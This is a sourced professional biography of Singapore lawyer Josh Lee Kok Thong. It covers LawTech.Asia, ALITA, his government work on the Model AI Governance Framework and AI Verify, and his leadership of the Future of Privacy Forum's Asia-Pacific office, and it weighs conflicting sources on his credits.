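# Josh Lee Kok Thong: a professional biography

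## Who is Josh Lee Kok Thong, and how did he move from law practice into technology?

Josh Lee Kok Thong is a Singapore-trained lawyer who works on data protection and the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). He runs the Asia-Pacific office of the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a US-based non-profit. He took up the post in July 2022 and still held it in late August 2026, according to his FPF staff biography, *Josh Lee Kok Thong*. Before that, he practised law briefly, worked on legal and AI policy for the Singapore government, and took a master's degree at Berkeley. He also co-founded LawTech.Asia, an online publication, and was the first chair of the Asia-Pacific Legal Innovation and Technology Association (ALITA), an industry body.

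Most of the record consists of friendly interviews and biographies that Lee or his employers supplied. These sources largely agree, but they often share wording, which makes their agreement less reassuring. A few of their claims do not match the original documents, though the errors are small.

### Institutions and terms

FPF brings companies, academics and consumer advocates together to work out privacy protections and usable business practices, and it publishes research and works with governments, according to *Knowledge Partners* by TechLaw.Fest, Singapore's annual conference on law and technology. FPF opened its Singapore office in August 2021.

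Several Singapore bodies come up repeatedly in Lee's career, and short biographies tend to confuse them. The Ministry of Law makes legal policy and prepares legislation. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) is the agency for the digital economy and media. The Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), the data protection regulator, is part of IMDA, and one official can hold a post in each. For example, when Lee interviewed Yeong Zee Kin for LawTech.Asia around the 2018 TechLaw.Fest, Yeong was both Assistant Chief Executive of IMDA and Deputy Commissioner of the PDPC.

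The overlap between IMDA and the PDPC explains why two sources name different employers for the same AI policy job. *Conversations with Josh Lee* (Chua and Htoo, 2021) places Lee at IMDA, while *5Qs with Josh Lee, Co-founder of LawTech.Asia* (Singapore Global Network, 2022) places him at the PDPC.

The Singapore Academy of Law (SAL) is a public body for the legal profession, separate from the ministry and the regulators. Its Law Reform Committee publishes proposals on the law, and SAL organises TechLaw.Fest with the Ministry of Law.

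Legal technology means tools for doing legal work, such as a program that reads a contract and flags the risky clauses. Technology law is the law that governs technology, such as an offence of publishing someone's personal information online in order to harass them. People in Lee's circle call these "the tech of law" and "the law of tech", and Singapore Academy of Law's *TechLaw.Fest Returns for a Second Year with Renewed Focus on Digital Transformation* (2019) uses the same phrases. The two can overlap. Jennifer Lim Wei Zhen, a lawyer who worked with Lee on LawTech.Asia, explained the distinction in an interview with Asia Law Portal, a website on the business of law in the region, but her advice for people entering the law of tech included automating a company's contracts, which is legal technology. Lee started in legal technology, but his salaried work since about 2019 has been mostly in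 technology law.

### Training and practice

Lee earned his law degree (LL.B.) from Singapore Management University (SMU) in 2015 and joined the Singapore Bar in 2016, according to TechLaw.Fest's *Mr Josh Lee Kok Thong*. He then practised in disputes and international arbitration, in which arbitrators instead of courts settle cross-border disputes privately. Most of his biographies mention only "a large Singaporean law firm", but he told Chua and Htoo in an interview that it was Lee & Lee. He called himself an international arbitration lawyer in that interview but also spoke of courtroom advocacy "as a litigator", so he probably handled more than one kind of dispute.

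Lee was at the Ministry of Law by the end of 2018, so he had practised for less than three years after his call to the Bar, and perhaps much less. Future of Privacy Forum staff say he spent five years in government before starting his postgraduate studies in autumn 2021. If that is exact, he practised for a few months at most. In the 2021 interview, though, Lee said he had worked for five years altogether, which fits the dates better.

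He has said that, as a practising lawyer, he found it meaningful to help clients and argue their cases but hard to manage their expectations, especially when the bill arrived. He worried about leaving practice, and told Chua and Htoo that an internship in government or in a company's legal department would have spared him much of that worry. He now urges law students to try internships outside law firms.

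He has given at least two slightly different accounts of his turn to technology. In an interview with Asia Law Portal while he chaired ALITA, he said he began to wonder before graduating what technology would do to legal practice. At a conference on the future of lawyering, he met a group of law students from Legal Hackers Singapore, the local chapter of an international network for people interested in law and technology. He told Singapore Global Network in 2022 that he attended the conference upon graduating. In both accounts, he describes the meeting as his first step into the field.

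Lee's frustration with the profession came from his time in practice. He recalled long nights on emails, affidavits and discovery applications (requests that the other side hand over documents), and he thought that partners more willing to automate could have spared junior lawyers much of this work. In the 2022 interview, he said he often stayed until 3 a.m. preparing papers to be posted to Canada because his boss refused to use Dropbox. That story fits what he told Chua and Htoo about the profession as a whole, that the hardest obstacle to digitalisation is the lawyer's mindset. As evidence, he pointed to the pandemic, when firms and courts took up video hearings and remote working within weeks and the legal system did not collapse.

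He also told Asia Law Portal that he had begun to think about broader trends that would call for policy decisions, "more like a futurist", and that this led to LawTech.Asia. All of this is his own recollection, given when he already led organisations that promote legal technology, but the details are modest and consistent across interviews.

### LawTech.Asia

LawTech.Asia gives its founding year as 2016, which would be the year Lee joined the Bar. Little of his own work there dates from its first year or so, as only one of the 23 pages of posts archived under his name predates early 2018. He told Asia Law Portal that he had to force himself to write in the beginning, and that having to research and defend a view taught him more than reading would have.

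LawTech.Asia's founders complained that discussion of law and technology neglected Asia. They wanted to encourage serious writing on the subject and to interest lawyers, students and the public in legal innovation. The team is made up of unpaid law students and graduates, who write and edit articles and share the work of running partnerships, social media and seminars. In its review of 2018, LawTech.Asia reported 28 articles and a team that had grown from five to 14, and said it wanted to become "The Economist of legal technology in Asia". In November 2018, it helped organise a regional Legal Hackers summit, which drew more than twenty chapter organisers from at least ten countries.

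Early articles were mostly conference reports and interviews, with some product reviews. Lee interviewed Andrew Arruda, head of the legal research company ROSS Intelligence, and edited a review of the contract software Zegal. From 2019 the site also trained student writers through an Associate Author Programme, which gave each student a mentor from the team and a reviewer from the profession. The first run, in partnership with SMU's Legal Innovation and Technology Club, took two students, including Lau (2019), whom Lee mentored. By the third run, in 2020, the programme had five students and a second partner, the National University of Singapore (NUS) group alt+law.

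SAL became the site's strategic media partner in 2019. LawTech.Asia announced that SAL would lend its "networks, platforms and information", and did not mention money. Paul Neo, then SAL's chief operating officer, called the site "a neutral and credible partner". This was useful recognition for an unpaid student-run publication. But the partnership also complicates the claim to neutrality, because SAL organises TechLaw.Fest, which LawTech.Asia covers every year as an official media partner.

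The site kept publishing after its founders finished their studies. Lee interviewed Justice Kwek Mean Luck of Singapore's High Court for LawTech.Asia at TechLaw.Fest in September 2025, and in 2026 he and Elizabeth Thomas wrote a long retrospective on the event. He also edited an article by Catherine Shen on legal technology in China, based on her visits to companies in Beijing and Shenzhen. The site began by covering tools for lawyers, but much of it is now about the law of AI. A newer series publishes essays from SMU's class on AI law, policy and ethics, a subject Lee teaches there. He edits the essays, which include a student's law reform paper on criminal liability and generative AI.

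Sources disagree about who founded LawTech.Asia with Lee. Asia Law Portal gave the last five places on its list of thirty people to watch in the business of law in 2019 to the LawTech.Asia team. SMU reported the honour in its alumni news and described three of the five as co-founders. Nine months later, LawTech.Asia published a notice of ALITA's launch that named a different three.

| Source | Co-founders | Other team members listed |
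|---|---|---|
| SMU, alumni news on the 2019 list | Lee, Irene Ng, Wan Ding Yao | None |
| LawTech.Asia (2019), notice of ALITA's launch | Lee, Jennifer Lim Wei Zhen, Wan Ding Yao | Andrew Wong |
| Asia Law Portal, the 2019 list itself | No one labelled | Lee, Amelia Chew, Lim, Wan, Ng |
| LawTech.Asia, "About" page | No one labelled | Lee, Lim, Wan, Xie Huiling |

The launch notice is more reliable than SMU's item. It came from the publication itself, and its writer used the label with some care, since Andrew Wong is listed only as a member. Lim's biography at NUS Law also credits her as a co-founder. SMU's item appears to contain at least one mistake. It calls Ng an SMU alumna, but her law degree is from NUS, according to CMS's *Irene Ng Šega*, her employer's biography of her. That biography doesn't mention LawTech.Asia. Lee, Lim and Wan are therefore the best-supported founders. Ng was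 on the team by the end of 2018 and may have been there from the start, but SMU's item is the only evidence that she co-founded the publication.

### ALITA

Lee told Singapore Global Network that after some years of running the publication LawTech.Asia, "I was asked to start an industry body". He did not say who asked him. The body, ALITA, was an attempt to organise the field. Lim also counts herself among its co-founders, so "first chair" is a safer description of Lee's role than "founder".

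ALITA launched on 5 September 2019 at TechLaw.Fest. According to Out-Law News' *Asia-Pacific legal tech body launches to promote collaboration*, it aimed to support the development and teaching of legal technology, help national associations, and get those associations working with regulators, law firms and technology companies. Justice Lee Seiu Kin of Singapore's Supreme Court chaired its eight-member Board of Advisors, which included Paul Neo of SAL and Andrew Arruda, whom Josh Lee had interviewed the year before. Josh Lee chaired the twelve-member Steering Committee that ran the association. Four of its members came from LawTech.Asia and another five organised Legal Hackers chapters in Singapore, Seoul, Tokyo, India and Hong Kong, so ALITA was largely Josh Lee's existing network with a formal structure and senior patrons.

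ALITA's members are organisations, and their number grew quickly. LawTech.Asia reported more than 50 in 15 countries at the launch. Thirteen months later, Justice Lee (2020), in *Closing Remarks of Justice Lee Seiu Kin at ALITA Session at TechLaw.Fest*, reported more than 150 from over 20 jurisdictions, and Legal 500's *In-House Technology in Asia Pacific* (2020) gives around 150 in 20 countries. None of these figures is an outside audit. The judge chaired ALITA's advisers, and the Legal 500 article drew heavily on an interview with Josh Lee. The figures do show that law firms, universities and technology companies were willing to be named as members, but it is harder to tell from them how much the members then did.

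The most substantial product is the *State of Legal Innovation in Asia-Pacific* report, known as SOLIA. SAL released the first edition at a Stanford conference in April 2019, slightly before ALITA began. Lee edited the second with Jerrold Soh, a law academic at SMU. It covered 12 jurisdictions and four law firms, according to the *2020 State of Legal Innovation in Asia-Pacific Report* (2020) from the SMU Centre for AI and Data Governance, where Lee was then a research fellow. Local contributors wrote the country chapters, and innovation staff at the four firms wrote the case studies of their own firms. In *State of Legal Innovation in Asia-Pacific*, Soh and Lee acknowledged that their editing of the case studies was "more focused on aesthetics than academics". The report is best read as a survey of what people in each place were trying, with little independent testing of whether it worked.

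ALITA released that edition in October 2020 alongside a toolkit for drawing up legal innovation strategies and a Legal Tech Observatory, a set of tools for following projects across the region. Lee told Legal 500 that the observatory was "probably the world's first", and Justice Lee called it the world's first in his speech. Annual awards followed. The next SOLIA report that LawTech.Asia records came out in 2025. ALITA reported in LEGAL SEA that nearly 90% of the people who answered the report's survey use AI in their work, and that about half of those use both general and specialist legal tools. People who answer a legal innovation survey are likely to be keener on AI than lawyers in general, so the figure may not hold for the wider profession.

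By then Lee had stepped back from chairing the association. Chua and Htoo still introduced him as chairperson in September 2021, but by April 2022, while he was at Berkeley, he was describing himself as a director. Adeline Chin and Brian Tang, both members of the original Steering Committee, now lead the association as co-chairs.

According to his TechLaw.Fest biography, Asia Law Portal named him one of Asia's "Top 30 To Watch" in both 2019 and 2023. The 2019 claim is correct, though he shared the last five places with his LawTech.Asia colleagues, and the editor compiled the list partly from readers' suggestions. The 2023 claim is wrong. Lee is not on that year's list, *30 people to watch in the business of law in Asia*. He is on a separate Asia Law Portal list, *Asia Pacific region legal tech innovators*, which also has thirty names, all people the website had already interviewed. His biography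 appears to confuse the two lists.

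## What did he work on in the Singapore government?

Lee held two government jobs before he left to study in 2021. At the Ministry of Law he was an Assistant Director for Legal Policy and worked on new legislation. In 2019 he moved to the AI governance team at IMDA and the PDPC. Outside these jobs, he sat on an SAL subcommittee that studied criminal liability for harm caused by AI. Official documents show what these bodies produced but rarely who did which part, so the main source for Lee's contributions is his own account.

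### Legislation at the Ministry of Law

Lee told Chua and Htoo that the ministry gave him the chance to work on the technology-related parts of legislation. He mentioned a new doxxing offence, amendments to the Electronic Transactions Act, and new computer offences in the Penal Code, Singapore's main criminal statute.

Parliament passed the Penal Code changes in May 2019, and most took effect on 1 January 2020. Singapore's Ministry of Law, in *Commencement of Amendments to the Penal Code and Other Legislation* (2019), listed new offences of making, possessing or sharing voyeuristic recordings and intimate images, and an offence of sexual exposure that covers sending unsolicited pictures ("cyber-flashing"). Lee probably meant these by "computer offences", his own description, since technology had made such conduct easier. He may also have meant two offences that a Penal Code Review Committee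 sketched in 2018 for people who make or control dangerous computer programs. The committee thought it premature to legislate, according to the Singapore Academy of Law's *Report on Criminal Liability, Robotics and AI Systems* (2021), and both remained proposals in 2021.

The doxxing offence is easier to match to the record. The bill, which the ministry brought to Parliament in April 2019, made it a crime to publish identifying details, such as a phone number or workplace, in order to harass or threaten someone or to make violence against them easier. Singapore's Ministry of Law, in *Enhancements to the Protection from Harassment Act* (2019), linked the problem to online "vigilantism". The offence depends on what the person posting intends or knows, so someone who posts a video of an incident to show what happened, or to help identify a culprit, does not commit it. The bill also provided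 for a specialist harassment court, which would aim to hear urgent applications for protection within 72 hours, or within 24 where there was a risk of violence. Lee said he "helped introduce" the amendments and cited them as a memorable example of the lasting effect he wants his work to have.

The amendments to the Electronic Transactions Act adopted a United Nations model law, with modifications, and gave electronic bills of lading the same legal force as paper ones, according to IMDA's *Electronic Transactions Act Amended To Facilitate Electronic Transactions* (2021). A bill of lading is the document a carrier issues for a cargo, and whoever holds the original can usually claim the goods. Anyone can copy an electronic file, so the law has to settle what counts as holding the original. The amendments took effect on 19 March 2021, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Electronic Transactions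 Act amended on 19 March 2021* (2021).

By then Lee had been out of the Ministry of Law for more than a year, so he probably worked on the reform in its early stages. Reed Smith's *What is the Electronic Transactions Act?* (2021) describes a review by many ministries and agencies before IMDA began consulting the public in June 2019. IMDA and the communications ministry led the reform, and the Ministry of Law, including Lee, presumably supported them.

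### The AI governance team and the Model Framework

Lee described his move to AI policy as "quite a natural transition". He had been reading about AI and going to events on it, including a conference on AI and legal liability hosted by the PDPC's Deputy Commissioner. The Deputy Commissioner then told him about an opening on the AI governance team. Lee did not name the official, but it was probably Yeong Zee Kin, who held the post when Lee interviewed him for LawTech.Asia.

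According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Announces new APAC Director* (2022), Lee had worked at the PDPC for three years by July 2022, which suggests he started in mid-2019, shortly after Parliament passed the criminal law changes. He had no technical training, and told Chua and Htoo that he prepared with books, conferences and courses from AI Singapore, a national AI programme.

His best-documented task in government was drafting the second edition of the Model AI Governance Framework. Singapore launched the first edition at Davos in January 2019, probably before he joined, and released the second there a year later. PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) is voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy AI at scale. Its two principles are that decisions made with AI should be explainable, transparent and fair, and that AI systems should put people's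 interests first, including their safety. It turns these principles into practical steps in four areas, which PDPC's *Responsible AI Made Easy for Organisations* (2020) and Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Verify* both summarise.

| Area | What organisations should do |
|---|---|
| Internal governance | Give staff clear roles and training, and set procedures for monitoring risk |
| Human involvement | Decide how much control a person keeps over a decision, given how likely and how severe the harm could be |
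| Operations | Check data for quality and bias, and review and tune models regularly |
| Communication | Tell people when AI is in use and how it may affect them, and give them a way to ask for a review |

The framework describes three arrangements for human involvement. A human "in the loop" makes the final decision after the AI offers suggestions. A human "over the loop" supervises and can step in, as a driver can ignore a navigation system's route. With a human "out of the loop", the system decides and acts alone. A shop might reasonably let software choose which products to recommend, but a wrong medical diagnosis could do far more harm.

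The second edition clarified the supervisor's role in the middle arrangement and added two factors that organisations could consider, namely whether a harm is reversible and whether human involvement is practical. It also added industry examples and new measures, such as checking that a model still works when it receives unexpected inputs. A self-assessment guide, developed with the World Economic Forum, came out alongside it.

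These are useful improvements to an existing document. The PDPC kept the four-part structure and renamed two of the parts. The framework won its best-known honour, a United Nations-linked prize, in 2019, before the second edition, so Lee's drafting cannot have contributed to the win.

### From the testing framework to AI Verify

Lee also told Chua and Htoo that he had worked on IMDA's AI governance testing framework. A company can say it follows voluntary guidance without having to prove it. PDPC's *Developing the MVP for AI Governance Testing Framework* (2021), issued on 14 July, set out a way to check such claims. "MVP" stands for minimum viable product, a basic first version. Josephine Teo, then Minister for Communications and Information, announced the work on testing and certification the same day in *Keynote Address by Minister Josephine Teo at the ATxAI Conference* (2021).

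The draft listed 12 principles, including explainability, fairness and security. Each was to have a definition, test criteria, a testing procedure and a way to measure the result. Some tests would be statistical, while others would check documents, such as a record of who is responsible for a system. The PDPC also wanted thresholds for acceptable results but acknowledged that many measures did not yet have any.

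This framework became AI Verify, which Singapore launched in May 2022. In *Singapore launches world's first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022), the Ministry of Communications and Information called it an "AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit" and said it was still a minimum viable product. In a launch statement published by IMDA, Singapore Airlines said it had helped bring the testing framework to that stage. Future of Privacy Forum also traces AI Verify to a framework that Singapore began developing after early 2020, but it employed Lee by the time it published that account.

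AI Verify also kept the same components and reduced the 12 principles to 11 by merging repeatability with reproducibility. It came with software that companies could run on their own systems. The pilot did not yet have tests for three of the principles, including security, and the government warned that passing did not guarantee a system was safe or free of bias.

Lee worked on AI Verify's early design but probably not on the finished product, because he was at Berkeley when it launched. It is unclear how much he contributed to the design. The July 2021 paper lists two of his colleagues as contacts, but that may only be because he was about to go on study leave.

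Singapore has kept adding to this work since he left. Microsoft's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023) describes a new foundation through which open-source developers could help build testing tools. The foundation has since released Project Moonshot, a toolkit for evaluating large language models, and worked with IMDA on a separate governance framework for generative AI.

In January 2026, IMDA published a framework for AI agents, which can plan and act with some independence. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information said in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that the new framework builds on the 2020 one. Under the framework, organisations should limit an agent's risks before deploying it, keep people accountable, use technical controls and help end users act responsibly, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance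 framework for agentic AI launched* (2026).

The PDPC followed in July 2026 with guidelines on personal data. *Singapore sets AI-specific privacy guidelines but avoids prescribed rules* (Chng, 2026) reported that organisations must now tell people explicitly when they use such data to train or improve generative AI, but can choose how. The government also encouraged companies to publish plain-language information cards for their chatbots. The cards are voluntary, as the Model Framework was in Lee's time.

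### The report on criminal liability

The Model Framework does not address who is legally liable when AI causes harm. SAL's Law Reform Committee set up a Subcommittee on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence to study such questions, and Lee and Yeong were among its members. The subcommittee produced four reports in 2020 and 2021. The last, in February 2021, dealt with criminal law.

Criminal law usually requires a wrongful act and a blameworthy state of mind. An AI system cannot be convicted because it has no legal personality, and the people behind it may be many and far removed from the harm. The subcommittee thought liability would probably depend on how serious and likely the harm is in that setting, how automated the system is, and how much a person oversees its decisions.

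Suppose a shopping centre's heavy cleaning robot knocks over a shopper, who breaks a hip. The risk of physical injury in a crowded place is serious enough that criminal law could apply. Automation is high because the robot plans its own route. Oversight depends on how the centre runs the robot. If a guard watches it on a screen and can stop it, the guard is the "user-in-charge", and a court can ask whether the guard was careless. If nobody is watching, there is no user-in-charge, and investigators have to look at the centre's management, the manufacturer or the software developer.

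The subcommittee also separated intentional from non-intentional harm. If a teenager covers the robot's sensors so that it will hit someone, the teenager is plainly to blame, and the only question is whether an existing offence covers the act. The Computer Misuse Act covers hacking into a system to make it cause damage, but probably not blocking its sensors. The Penal Code offence of using criminal force may apply, but it covers only injury, fear or annoyance, not purely financial loss. The subcommittee therefore recommended reviewing existing laws to find and fill such gaps.

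Unintended harm is harder to deal with. A person can commit some Penal Code offences through negligence, which means failing to act as a reasonable person would. But these offences mostly concern danger to life or physical safety, so an AI failure that disrupted banks or broadband might fall outside them. Courts would also have to decide what a reasonable person does with a new technology, and developers could not be sure in advance what the courts would decide.

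Proof is also a problem. If the guard was asleep, the case resembles any other negligence case. If the guard was alert and the robot mistook the shopper for open floor, the fault might lie in the code, the training data or the difference between the test site and the shopping centre. Prosecutors would have to find the cause, work out who was responsible for it and show that this person had been careless. With some machine-learning systems, finding the cause may be practically impossible.

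The subcommittee examined three alternatives to relying on negligence. One was to give AI systems legal personality, as companies have, so that a court could convict the system itself. This would reduce the need to trace a fault to a particular person. But it is unclear how punishment would deter a machine, and the people responsible could use the machine's liability to escape their own. The subcommittee found the case against the idea stronger, at least at that stage of the technology.

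Another option was to adopt the two offences from the 2018 Penal Code review. The first would punish anyone who makes, alters or uses a program so carelessly that it endangers life or is likely to hurt someone, even if nobody is hurt. The second would punish a person who has control of a harmful program and knowingly fails to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Each would carry up to a year in prison and a fine of up to S$5,000. They would make it easier to identify who is responsible, including developers, but courts would still have to decide what counts as careless or reasonable. The subcommittee preferred to confine any such offence to high-risk uses or to spell out the duties in legislation.

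The last alternative was based on workplace safety law, which requires employers to take all reasonably practicable measures to prevent harm. For AI, the duty would fall on whoever is best placed to prevent it. In the invented case, prosecutors could ask whether the shopping centre had tested the robot among crowds and limited its speed, without having to establish why it moved as it did. This is the most practical answer to the problem of proof, but it places a heavy burden on defendants, and the subcommittee thought it would suit only exceptional risks.

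The Singapore Academy of Law says in its summary that the report does not seek to advance one approach over others. That is true of the overall conclusion, but the subcommittee had doubts about legal personality and expected that regulators' sanctions, such as civil fines or suspended licences, would often be a better response than prosecution.

### How much of the credit is Lee's?

Future of Privacy Forum's biography of Lee says that he "authored" the report on criminal liability. The report's front matter lists eleven subcommittee members, including two co-chairs, and a separate editor, Simon Constantine of SAL. A footnote also thanks Geraldine Zhang of SMU and Zane Chong Weng Teng of NUS for help with the research and writing. Lee may have written much of the text, as his experience suited the subject, but the report does not single him out, so "co-authored" would be safer. The law firm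 of Wong, a fellow member, more carefully describes Wong as having "contributed to the writing" of another of the reports, *Applying Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Reform*.

The same biography overstates Lee's position when it says that he "managed Singapore's overall AI governance policies". In 2021, he told Chua and Htoo that he was a manager in the team and said, "I support the development of AI governance initiatives". The July 2021 testing paper names another manager and a deputy director in the team. Future of Privacy Forum's *Yeong Zee Kin* says that Yeong "spearheaded" the Model Framework. When FPF announced Lee's appointment in 2022, it said only that he had "helped draft" the framework and worked on AI governance strategy, which fits the other evidence much better.

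FPF's claim that he served "half a decade" in government before his postgraduate studies is also doubtful, since it leaves so little time for his law practice. The dates fit better if the five years include his year at Berkeley. He described that year as a sabbatical, so he was probably still a government employee, and FPF's figure of three years at the PDPC also works only if that year is included. He could then have joined the Ministry of Law in 2017 and reached five years by mid-2022.

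## How did he come to lead FPF's Asia-Pacific office, and what has it produced?

FPF opened its Singapore office in August 2021 under Clarisse Girot, who had worked for France's data protection regulator. It announced Lee as Managing Director in July 2022, and he took over an office that already had projects under way. Since then, FPF APAC has mainly published comparisons of data protection and AI rules across the region. Dominic Paulger, who was there before Lee, wrote most of the major ones.

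### From Berkeley to Singapore

Lee began a master of laws (LL.M.) at the University of California, Berkeley, in autumn 2021, specialising in law and technology, and graduated in 2022. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, he made the Dean's List, held a fellowship and a scholarship, and was LL.M. editor of the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*. He also co-founded B-LIT, a student group for legal innovation. In April 2022 he told Singapore Global Network that he and some classmates still hoped to start it, so it was very new when he left.

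He also said in that interview that he wanted to work in Silicon Valley as a "policy-shaper". Instead, the interview led to a job in Singapore, as Lee recounted in Future of Privacy Forum's *Meet Josh Lee Kok Thong, FPF Asia Pacific's Managing Director*. He shared the earlier interview on LinkedIn, and Girot, who knew him from his government work, got in touch and introduced him to FPF's chief executive, Jules Polonetsky. After they talked, Polonetsky told him FPF wanted him for something "more senior", which suggests they had first discussed a lesser post. Lee also had an offer from a global technology company, but he said he chose FPF because he could build something there and shape it himself.

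This happened quickly. The interview appeared on 4 April, and FPF published Lee's account on its website on 14 July. The account is his own, but Polonetsky could have corrected it. In the appointment announcement, Polonetsky called Lee "an experienced data protection expert". That was a little generous, because Lee had worked mostly on AI at the data protection regulator.

### What he took over

Girot brought much of the office's early work with her. She had led a data privacy project at the Asian Business Law Institute (ABLI), a subsidiary of SAL, since 2017. The project studied the rules on sending personal data out of 14 Asian jurisdictions, according to FPF's *FPF Launches Asia-Pacific Region Office*. FPF and ABLI then signed an agreement to continue this work together, but the date is uncertain. FPF's *Clarisse Girot* gives July 2021, while FPF's *The Asia-Pacific Team* gives September.

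Girot led the office for less than a year. In that time it began a large study with ABLI on consent and held a policy dialogue with the Asian Development Bank. It also had a good relationship with the PDPC, which hosted the office's first event.

Lee announced three priorities, which he called continuity, construction and visibility. Continuity meant finishing the consent study and keeping up the office's monthly calls on privacy developments. Construction meant building a network of members and partners who would share information across the region. Visibility meant making FPF "top-of-mind" when people in the region discussed data and technology policy. Continuity is the easiest to check, since the office completed the consent study in November 2022. The evidence for the other two is mostly FPF's own reports of its events.

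His first public event in the job was a panel on 21 July 2022, during the annual data protection week of the PDPC, the agency he had recently worked for. The panel covered data localisation (requiring companies to keep data inside a country) and the rules for sending data abroad.

### The team

The office is small. FPF's staff pages and event programmes identify these people, apart from Lee:

| Name | Role | Dates | Earlier work |
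|---|---|---|---|
| Dominic Paulger | Policy Manager, then Deputy Director for Asia-Pacific and China | Before July 2022 to at least July 2026 | Public policy at Amazon Web Services; research assistant to Girot at ABLI |
| Sakshi Shivhare | Policy Associate | On the staff in late 2025; has since left | Legal teams at technology companies |
| Bilal Mohamed | Policy Analyst, then Policy Manager for India | On the staff in late 2025; Policy Manager by July 2026 | Office of an Indian technology minister |
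| Lauren Koek and Valentina Curatella | Interns | July 2026 | Not given |

Paulger and Hunter Dorwart were both at the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) before Lee. In its list of publications, FPF places a report on consent in Australia by Paulger and Elizabeth Santhosh before the interview that introduced Lee. FPF credits Dorwart, who wrote its early analyses of Chinese data law, with work from December 2020 onwards, including a guide to data localisation in China published five months before Lee's appointment.

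Lee also leads FPF's India team, according to FPF's *The FPF India Team*. The Asia-Pacific office can also call on outside senior fellows, including Yeong Zee Kin, who led the AI governance work when Lee was in government and now heads SAL, and Haksoo Ko, a former chair of South Korea's data protection regulator.

### Consent and AI governance

The consent study was the office's first big project. A company usually needs a legal reason to use someone's personal data, and the most familiar is the person's consent. FPF and ABLI examined how far the law in each of 14 jurisdictions relies on consent and what other reasons it accepts. They published a report on each jurisdiction and then a comparison of all 14. Girot's team designed the project, and Lee's role was to see it to completion. IAPP's *Dominic Paulger*, a speaker biography from a professional body for privacy specialists, credits Paulger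 with the comparison.

The office next took up a subject closer to Lee's old job. In October 2023, IMDA and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a "crosswalk", a table showing where AI Verify, the testing toolkit Lee had worked on at an early stage, overlaps with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. A company using one can use the table to see how much of the other it has already covered.

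*Explaining the Crosswalk* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2023) explains how to read the table. NIST's framework sets out steps for managing risk, whereas AI Verify is a set of tests and checks, so one check can match several steps. For example, one accountability check in AI Verify appears under two parts of NIST's "Govern" function. The crosswalk leaves out AI Verify's software tests because NIST has no equivalent toolkit. A company could still use the results of those tests, since the fairness test produces some of the measures that NIST suggests for comparing how a system treats different groups.

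FPF concluded that the crosswalk's practical relevance for organisations active in both countries "cannot be overstated". That is too strong, because the table shows where two voluntary documents overlap, and FPF gave no example of a company that had saved time or money by using it. AI Verify also did not yet cover generative AI, though NIST (2025) has since published a second crosswalk with AI Verify that covers it.

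*Navigating Governance Frameworks for Generative AI Systems in the Asia-Pacific* (Paulger, 2024) is the office's main work on generative AI. It compares Australia, China, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Lee was one of its six reviewers. The project began in April 2023 and combined a study of laws and official guidance with two roundtables, one in person with the PDPC and one online. Regulators, companies, academics and civil society groups took part. The discussions followed the Chatham House Rule, which protects speakers' identities, so readers cannot tell which ideas came from companies and which from regulators.

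Paulger found that only China had passed binding rules specifically for generative AI. The other four relied mostly on voluntary guidance and consultation. Even so, policymakers in all five places worried about the same risks: factual errors, lack of transparency, misuse of personal data, malicious use and bias. They also agreed that people should be able to tell when AI has produced content and trace its origin.

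The report's most useful point is that data protection law already bound developers, even where no AI law existed, because they had trained several models on data about real people. South Korea's regulator, for instance, issued enforcement decisions against OpenAI in July 2023. Paulger urged governments to explain how their existing laws apply and to align new rules with international ones. The report leaves out copyright, competition and jobs, and parts of it are now dated. Japan has since passed an AI Promotion Act, which the office has also analysed, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Dominic Paulger*.

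### Vietnam's data laws

In December 2025, FPF published a brief on two new Vietnamese laws. One protects personal data, and the other, the Data Law, covers all digital data and treats it as a national asset. FPF lists the brief under Lee's and Paulger's names, and its page *Sakshi Shivhare* also lists it under Shivhare's.

The personal data law took effect on 1 January 2026. A company that sends personal data out of Vietnam must usually assess the risks and file the assessment with the Ministry of Public Security within 60 days of starting the transfer. Breaking the transfer rules can cost a company up to 5% of its previous year's revenue. The Data Law adds controls on data that matters to national security or the economy. A company must notify the authorities before exporting "important" data, and it needs their approval to export "core" data.

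The government issued a decree with the detailed rules on 31 December, and FPF updated its brief to match. Under the decree, companies no longer need a separate assessment under the Data Law when the important or core data is also personal data. The decree also exempts many routine transfers, such as those needed to manage staff contracts or book a hotel.

### The 2026 brief on data transfers

*Navigating Cross-Border Data Transfers in the APAC Region* (Paulger, 2026), which Lee edited, is the office's most ambitious recent publication. The July 2026 survey updates a shorter brief from September 2023.

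The earlier brief covered China, Indonesia, Japan, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Navigating Cross-Border Data Transfers in the Asia-Pacific region (APAC)*, the brief's main finding was that four of the six had fairly similar rules, while China and Vietnam differed because they required companies to file detailed assessments with a regulator.

Paulger sorts the rules for sending data abroad into five types. A government can approve certain destinations in advance (whitelisting). It can accept safeguards, such as a contract that binds the recipient to protect the data. It can accept the consent of the person whose data is being sent, or allow transfers that are necessary for a purpose such as carrying out a contract with that person. The fifth type, new in the 2026 edition, is a blacklist, which lets a company send data anywhere the government has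 not restricted.

A retailer that wants to keep records of its customers in Malaysia, India and Vietnam on a server in Australia would face different rules for each country. For the Malaysian customers, it could assess Australian law itself and rely on that assessment for three years, or use standard contract clauses. Once India's new transfer rules take effect in May 2027, it could send the Indian customers' data unless the government had restricted the transfer. In Vietnam, it would normally have to file its assessment with the Ministry of Public Security, which could stop the transfer on national security grounds.

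Paulger identifies six regional trends, of which the move towards safeguards is the best supported. Since March 2024, Thailand has recognised standard contracts from both the European Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Malaysia issued guidance in 2025 that accepts contracts, company-wide rules and certificates. In March 2026, Singapore extended the list of international privacy certificates that companies can rely on.

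The claim that whitelisting is expanding is weaker. The brief's comparison table marks four countries as having a whitelist, but none had a working one. Australia and Thailand had not approved any destinations, Indonesia had not issued the detailed rules, and Sri Lanka had suspended its provisions. Paulger also counts Malaysia as part of the trend, although Malaysia abolished a whitelist it had never used and left companies to judge other countries' laws themselves.

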